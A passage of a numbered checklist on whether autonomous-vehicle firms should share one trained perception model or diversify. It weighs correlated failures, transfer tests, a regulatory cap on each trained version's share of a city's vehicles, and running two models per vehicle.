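4. Check what would remain shared. If both models learned from the same pictures, load the same map or trigger the same stopping rule, the firms may still fail together.
5. Put low and high estimates of t, p₁ and p₂ into the formula. If the answer changes within that range, more transfer tests are probably worth their cost.
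6. Choose one well-tested model if the alternative is much less safe or t is too high. Firms that share it still need staged updates and a tested replacement.
7. Choose different models across firms if t is low enough and someone can coordinate the choice. A regulator could limit the share of a city's vehicles that run one trained version, much as Geer and his co-authors proposed for operating systems. A limit on each supplier's market share would miss two suppliers that sell copies of the same model.
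8. Choose two models inside each vehicle if missed objects are the main concern and the vehicle can run both fast enough. Test the complete vehicle, including the rule that combines their answers. If every firm installs the same pair, treat the pair as one shared component.
9. Repeat the tests after each major release, as with the transfer matrix.
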